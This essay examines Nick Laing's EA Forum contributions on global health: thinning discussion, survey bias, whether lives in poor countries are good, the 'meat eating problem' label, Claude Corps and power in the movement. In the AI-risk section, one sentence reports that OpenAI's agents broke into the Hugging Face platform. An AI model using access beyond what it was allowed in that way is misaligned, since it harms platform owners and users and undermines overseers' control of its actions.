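Confirming the loop would require showing that attention followed the money and shifted more than progress in AI can explain. 80,000 Hours is a weak example because its staff put AI first six years before the smaller programme existed, and they cited new forecasts as their reason for going further in 2025. The loop may have made that decision easier if their funders shared their view of AI, but it was probably not the main cause.

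### Discussion on the EA Forum

Six days after thanking the staff of 80,000 Hours, Laing remarked that the forum was becoming "thin on the ground" for people in global health. A year later, in *GHD discussion here is slowly dying*, Laing (2026) used an AI coding tool to count the forum's posts and comments on global health and development (GHD). About 1 post in 20 was on the subject, the same proportion as before. But the average number of comments on each had fallen from more than 6 in December 2022, when he joined, to 2 in March 2026. The forum's staff had featured only two such posts in the past year.

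The fall in comments on global health posts would mean little if comments had fallen equally on every subject. Vasco Grilo, another user, noted that Laing's graph showed a fall of about 78 per cent since early 2021, when global health posts averaged about 9 comments. Over the same period, the total time people spent on the forum and the number of posts with at least two karma had both risen slightly. Grilo inferred that comments per post had probably changed little on the forum as a whole. This is reasonable but indirect, since people can read as much as before and comment less. A count of comments on AI and animal welfare posts would show whether they had fallen as much on those subjects.

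Laing offered seven possible explanations and was unsure of all of them. Discussion might have moved to newsletters and private chat groups, or into the offices of GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and the charity incubator AIM. The movement's focus had shifted towards AI and longtermism, and livelier debates about animal welfare might be drowning out other topics. Perhaps people thought the main questions in global health were settled, which he doubted. The forum's staff could have done more to promote the subject. People who work on global health might also feel less welcome. He felt this a little when he looked at the front page and saw "a sea of AI and animal welfare".

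The replies suggest that much of the discussion has moved elsewhere rather than stopped. Michael Plant described a workshop the day before where charity staff and academics compared ways of measuring wellbeing and health. Tony Senanayake thought people had often posted on the forum to build a reputation while looking for money or work, and that they now look for both in more specialised places. Nathan Young doubted that the forum's discussion of AI was much better, and suspected that technical debate in general now happened in private.

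Two users said they had stayed quiet because global health relies so heavily on evidence that amateurs have little to add. Laing disagreed, saying he found some technical AI threads harder to follow. In an earlier discussion, someone had suggested a financial reason. A person who cares only about global health can always earn money and give it to a proven charity, so working on a new idea has to do more good than those donations would. People working on catastrophic risks have no comparable fallback and have had a better chance of finding a funder.

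A user called Arepo blamed the movement's central organisations for moving their money and attention elsewhere. Arepo had recently joined an early-stage global health project and found that almost no funder in the movement would take an application. Laing suggested the Global Health Funding Circle, a group of donors, but agreed that projects from outside AIM had a hard time. Michael Townsend pointed out that Arepo had greatly underestimated how much Coefficient Giving spends on global health. The complaint about access still stands, because if most of the money goes through GiveWell and a few other evaluators, a newcomer with an idea has little to gain from presenting it on the forum.

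Laing did not think it would be a disaster if discussion of global health on the forum died out. He guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of members put more of their money or time into global health than into anything else, and said this might be 2 to 10 times the subject's share of forum posts. With 1 post in 20 on the subject, the ratio would be 2 to 4 by his figures. He also worried that grants would get less public scrutiny, and that fewer people would join the movement if the forum had little about helping people now. Toby Tremlett of the forum's staff was dismayed by the graph and announced a week-long global health event for April 2026.

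### The comment on the movement's successes

Fewer forum comments do not necessarily mean that less good is being done. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) called on the movement to make the transition to a post-AGI society its mission and to take up neglected questions such as AI persuasion and the welfare of AI systems. One commenter liked the idea but thought that MacAskill had judged the movement too much by its intellectual progress and too little by its results. The commenter listed recent successes, including progress against factory farming and the record $310 million that GiveWell had raised in the previous year from donors other than Open Philanthropy.

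The comment is almost certainly Laing's. MacAskill began his answer by thanking "Nick", and the list included three things Laing had mentioned with approval in signed posts earlier that year: the writer Rutger Bregman's publicity for "moral ambition", an item about shrimp on *The Daily Show*, and an AI video by 80,000 Hours.

MacAskill answered that effective altruists ask whether they are doing the most good, not just a lot of it, so with the wrong priorities they could lose much of their impact even if their projects succeeded. The $310 million shows that global health had not lost its donors. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, because established donors can keep increasing their donations for years after newcomers have started choosing other careers.

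### Laing's views on AI risk

Laing takes the dangers of AI seriously and has often praised people who explain them well. In September 2023 he recommended Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, as a public speaker after hearing her on a *Freakonomics* podcast series. In July 2025 he urged forum users to share an episode of the British podcast *The Rest Is Politics* with their friends. He called it one of the most compelling explanations of AI risk he had heard, though he disliked its proposal that England and the EU build their own models. A week later he congratulated 80,000 Hours on its AI video, which then had 2.5 million views, although he had criticised the organisation's change of strategy four months earlier.

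He trusts the companies that build AI much less. In February 2024 he asked why anyone treated their chief executives as authorities on safety, when their job is to make the business grow. He compared them to the heads of tobacco and oil companies. One user replied that hardly anyone saw Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as an authority on safety, but that there might be a case for seeing Dario Amodei of Anthropic that way.

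In comments from 2026, Laing wrote that self-regulation by harmful companies "never works". He would like governments to put auditors inside AI companies, as they do with banks, but does not expect it soon. He is troubled by the ties that METR and other outside evaluators have to the companies, but noted that METR revealed more than OpenAI did about how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. He also sees an opening for middle powers, because they have strong reasons to want AI to go well and the United States and China depend on their economies.

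Laing is keen to use AI himself. In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that places interns in non-profits for a year to help them use AI. Laing was "gutted" to learn it was open only to organisations in the United States, because he thought even one intern could make an enormous difference to OneDay Health.

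## How people in poor countries figure in the debate

Donors can spend money for people in poor countries, learn from someone who has worked there, or give people from those countries power over what gets funded. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion grant greatly increases spending on poor countries but leaves the choice of programmes with GiveWell. Laing offers knowledge from his medical work. He notices things that a researcher in London or San Francisco would probably miss, but he does not offer a Ugandan's perspective.

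### What people tell surveyors

In November 2022 the Happier Lives Institute recommended StrongMinds, which runs group therapy for women with depression in Uganda and Zambia. The institute's *Our 2022 charity recommendation* (2022) rates StrongMinds above cash transfers, deworming pills and bednets in almost all cases. The institute measures benefits in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is a one-point increase on a 0-to-10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year, so the ranking depends on people's own reports of how they feel.

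Before the end of that year, NickLaing replied that he loved StrongMinds and was thinking of donating to it. He estimated that depression or anxiety was the biggest medical problem for 10–20% of his patients, and he felt bad that his centres did nothing for them. But he did not trust the surveys, because in his experience people in northern Uganda give low scores before a project and high scores afterwards, whether or not it has helped. After one terrible farming course, he asked participants whether it had been as useful as they had written on the form. A couple laughed and said no, but that high grades might bring "more and better help in future". He thought this was a rational answer from people who rely on aid.

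Laing called this the "future hope" effect. He also worried that people try to please interviewers, and that interviewers push scores up because their jobs depend on good results. He had seen that happen in his own organisation's surveys. He made the same criticism of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and wanted researchers to rely on measures such as haemoglobin levels, school grades and household assets.

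Joel, a researcher at the institute, answered that the only study he knew of that tested whether people answer to please interviewers found an effect of about zero. He added that a bias of equal size in two programmes would not change which ranked higher, and that nobody can check a physical measure of feelings without asking people how they feel. Laing replied that hoping for more aid is different from wanting to please an interviewer. Most of the trials also compared therapy with no help at all, so any bias would count as a benefit of therapy.

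A researcher at Founders Pledge, which also recommended StrongMinds, raised a harder problem for Laing. People who received group therapy in a 2002 trial in Uganda reported very large gains, while those who received therapy without cash in a 2020 trial in Kenya reported none. If hope of aid could produce the Ugandan result, it should have raised the Kenyan scores too. Laing pointed out that the Kenyan trial used individual therapy and did not select people with depression. He also speculated that participants valued therapy less because they knew others were getting $1,000 in cash. But if he is right about the cash, the bias can lower scores as well as raise them, and researchers cannot correct for it without measuring it.

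Laing wanted a trial of therapy against cash of equal value. He expected cash to inflate people's answers far more, so a win for therapy would be very convincing. He said two such wins might lead him to quit his job and run therapy sessions. A win for cash would be much weaker evidence. Suppose therapy really adds 1 point of wellbeing and cash adds 0.8, but hope of more help raises the therapy scores by 0.2 and the cash scores by 0.6. The survey would show gains of 1.2 for therapy and 1.4 for cash, even though therapy helped more. Laing cited the Kenyan trial as a clear win for cash, but by his own reasoning some of that win may have come from people hoping for more help.

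As a cheaper test, Joel proposed telling a random subset of participants that their answers would not affect future help. Laing doubted that this would change their answers much but thought it was worth trying.

NickLaing believes large charities have a similar reason to exaggerate. In a later post, he wrote that big organisations fail all the time in Uganda but almost never admit it, because donors would stop giving. He praised GiveDirectly for publishing its failures, including the theft of more than $1 million in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Since giving people cash is one of the simplest forms of aid, he inferred that other charities must lose more and either hide it or fail to look for it. He has sometimes agreed to keep quiet about corruption he had found so that the charity would fix at least part of the problem. That may have been the best choice locally, but it means his readers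 cannot check much of his evidence.

### Whether lives in the poorest countries are good

Another argument began when a donor who had given $5,000 to save a child's life wrote a forum post imagining the child's future. A commenter objected that it is "shitty being a poor person in the poorest countries in the world", and gave Burkina Faso as an example. A girl there would probably undergo genital cutting and marry young. Many children go hungry and leave school unable to read, and people rate their lives at about 4 out of 10. The commenter still thought global health charities probably did good by preventing disease, but suspected that the average life these charities saved contained more bad than good.

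Laing answered that the score of 4 out of 10 came from a question about a ladder, with the best possible life for the respondent at the top and the worst at the bottom. People on a low rung can imagine a much better life but may still be happy with the one they have. In a survey that asked about happiness directly, 80 per cent of people in Burkina Faso said they were very happy or rather happy. Laing accepted that genital cutting and poor schooling were likely, but said that child marriage, stunting and mental illness each affected well under half the population. He answered the question of whether these lives were worth saving with "a resounding yes".

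He distrusts surveys, but he had already said that one-off surveys work well when people have nothing to gain from their answers. A national happiness poll meets that condition better than a form from a charity.

The commenter replied that the people GiveWell's charities help are poorer than the average citizen, and guessed that 20 to 30 per cent of the children in one study of very poor families had lives that were clearly bad on balance. The commenter also argued that no survey can settle how much happiness outweighs severe suffering. These are good reasons to think Laing was too certain. But the commenter had seen no good studies of happiness among the people these charities reach, and the case for doubt relied on a guess and a disputed moral view. The 80 per cent figure is at least based on what people said about their own lives.

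Laing also suggested changes to the donor's wording. In an early version, the donor imagined the child sheltering from "the sub-Saharan African heat", which Laing thought might seem a little patronising. He suggested a child studying to become a doctor, and later a child kicking a football instead of rocks.

### The "meat eater problem"

He made a similar request about the term "meat eater problem". Forum users use it for the argument that when donors save people's lives or raise their incomes, those people eat more animal products, and the extra animal suffering might outweigh the benefit to humans. On 12 October 2024 NickLaing proposed "meat eating problem" instead, crediting another user, JWS, with the idea.

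He thought the new name was more accurate, because the harm comes from eating meat and not from the people whose lives donors save. He thought it would be more persuasive too, since his friends outside the movement might listen to an argument about meat but would find it callous to call people the problem. He also thought it was unfair to apply the label to the world's poorest people, many of whom have little schooling, struggle to get by and have had no chance to think about the question.

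MichaelStJules, another user, objected that the new name could refer to meat eating in general. He suggested "meat eating backfire", which Laing liked because it implied that saving lives was a good aim to begin with. Someone else thought the old name was more accurate, since the argument is mainly about how much good it does to save a human life. The critics were right that "meat eating problem" leaves out this point, though "backfire" conveys part of it.

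North And said that any unfairness lay in the argument itself, and someone else added that a nicer name would not make it easier to accept. This answers Laing's point about persuasion well, but his point about fairness less well, because people can discuss an uncomfortable argument without naming it after the poor. MichaelStJules noted that the argument applies to rich countries too, where deaths from pandemics or nuclear war would also spare farmed animals. One critic saw no evidence that people in poor countries cared about the forum's language, but few of them are on the forum to object.

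Drawing on his experience, Laing wrote in a separate post that many people in northern Uganda eat meat only once or twice a month, mostly from animals that roam freely by day and often sleep indoors with the family. His intuition was that these animals have good lives on balance, despite disease and rough slaughter. If so, saving a life in a village there adds little animal suffering for now. But he thinks eggs may be a bigger problem than meat in Uganda, and a child saved today could live to see factory farms replace the homesteads.

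### Claude Corps and charities outside the United States

Laing was disappointed with Claude Corps because of who gets access to help. Anthropic's *Claude Corps* describes 1,000 early-career placements, each with a salary of $85,000. Applicants must have the right to work in the United States. The first 100 placements were due to start in October 2026, with more groups in March and August 2027.

One forum user joked that a fellow on an $85,000 salary would be the highest-paid person at their organisation. Laing replied that Anthropic could pay $200,000 if it liked, as long as the fellow helped OneDay Health make good use of AI. One $85,000 salary would pay to open 21 of his health centres at $4,000 each. If the programme ever reaches Uganda, the money would go much further if fellows were hired there at local salaries.

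There is no sign yet that Claude Corps will reach poor countries soon. Anthropic says it would like the program to be a model that other countries can copy. *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026) reported that the company would evaluate the first year before deciding whether to continue and expand. In October 2026 Anthropic added consultants for shorter projects, but *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) mentions no placements abroad.

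### Global or concentrated community building

Effective altruists have to make a similar choice about where to look for members. Around 2023, a community builder from South Africa who had lived in Boston for about seven years described two strategies on the forum. "Global EA" means spreading the movement's ideas as widely as possible, because people anywhere can learn to do more good. "Narrow EA" means seeking the few people likely to have the most influence, mainly at leading universities and in a handful of powerful countries. The writer had once believed in the global strategy but now leaned towards the narrow one.

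The case for concentrating community building in Britain and the United States is that influence is very unequal, money is limited, and both countries still have plenty of potential recruits. Flying someone from South Africa or India to a conference in either country often costs about four times as much as a local attendee's travel, and the visitor may need a visa. The writer argued that the turn towards AI and biosecurity makes this worse, because unequal development and opportunity leave fewer people outside rich countries able to contribute cost-effectively. The writer felt guilty about the money spent on their own move, since a graduate from Boston could have done the same work.

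Comparing fares alone overstates how much more it costs to bring distant members to a conference. Suppose a conference costs $1,500 per person to run, and travel costs $500 for a local member and $2,000 for a distant one. The totals are then $2,000 and $3,500, so the distant member has to produce 1.75 times as much value to justify the expense, rather than the four times that fares alone suggest. Holding more events in Africa and India would narrow the gap further.

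One commenter warned that if only a privileged minority gains power, its blind spots and self-interest will shape what the movement does, even if nobody intends it. Another thought the movement was good at working out who needed help but bad at giving them the power to act. The writer admitted having little empirical evidence and perhaps undervaluing diversity, and mainly wanted funders to say openly which strategy they were following. The narrow strategy makes most sense for influencing American AI policy and less for global health, where most of the work takes place in poor countries.

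### Who sets the priorities

A newcomer with a background in fish welfare and food systems in Uganda took effective altruism's introductory course and wrote a post describing doubts about the movement's priorities. The newcomer cited an audit that found $1.6 million of malaria aid had been mismanaged in Uganda, and described an animal welfare initiative that stalled when political priorities changed. AI safety at first sounded to the newcomer "more like science fiction than philanthropy", but made more sense after further reading. The newcomer also asked whether deworming was worthwhile where dirty water kept reinfecting people, and whether those closest to a problem should have more say in solving it.

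A user named Cullen replied that effective altruism is a question, not an ideology, and that its members had been debating these issues for about 20 years. The reply was welcoming but didn't address who gets to decide. Cost-effectiveness estimates can account for some of the newcomer's practical worries. For instance, if a tenth of bednets go missing, a cost of $5,000 per life saved rises to about $5,560. But the estimates don't show whether Ugandans would have chosen bednets first.

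*What three years of program delivery in West Africa taught me* (Kouadio, 2026) raised the question of power more directly. Arthur Kouadio, who lives in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, had seen well-funded programmes fail because the people running them lacked the systems to deliver. He wrote that people in poor countries rarely take part in decisions about AI, biosecurity and health that will affect them. In the comments, he added that recruiting more of them would not be enough if others still chose the cause areas and decided what counted as rigorous evidence. He expected a movement with more African members to give more weight to governance reform, regional trade and technology transfer.

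One commenter defended the movement's habit of choosing programmes that need little local knowledge, such as vaccines and cash transfers, saying that these work well and still lack money. Kouadio agreed that such programmes were brilliant, but said that many of the remaining problems were in areas like primary healthcare, where local politics and relationships matter most. His point will become more important as funding grows. An *Economist* article from August 2026, which Laing recommended, said the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as donors use up the cheapest options.

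Another forum user relayed a proposal to reserve some innovation funding for Africans, on the grounds that criteria designed for American and British projects would exclude promising ideas. Someone replied asking for specific examples of where the criteria had failed. Such a fund would send more money to African projects, but it would give Africans more power only if they also helped choose the grants.

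Laing has written little under his own name about who should hold power in the movement. A commenter who was probably Laing (another user called him "Nick") told Kouadio that he liked his thoughts but wanted to hear them in Kouadio's "raw, real, personal voice". The commenter also asked Kouadio to label text written with AI, though the forum introduced that rule only after Kouadio had posted. In a signed discussion from around February 2026, Laing said he was happy for people to use AI for research and brainstorming but wanted them to write every word of the final draft themselves. Another user answered that AI gives people who write less well a fairer chance of being heard. That could matter a great deal to people writing in a second language, for whom labelling AI text is a much smaller burden than not using AI.
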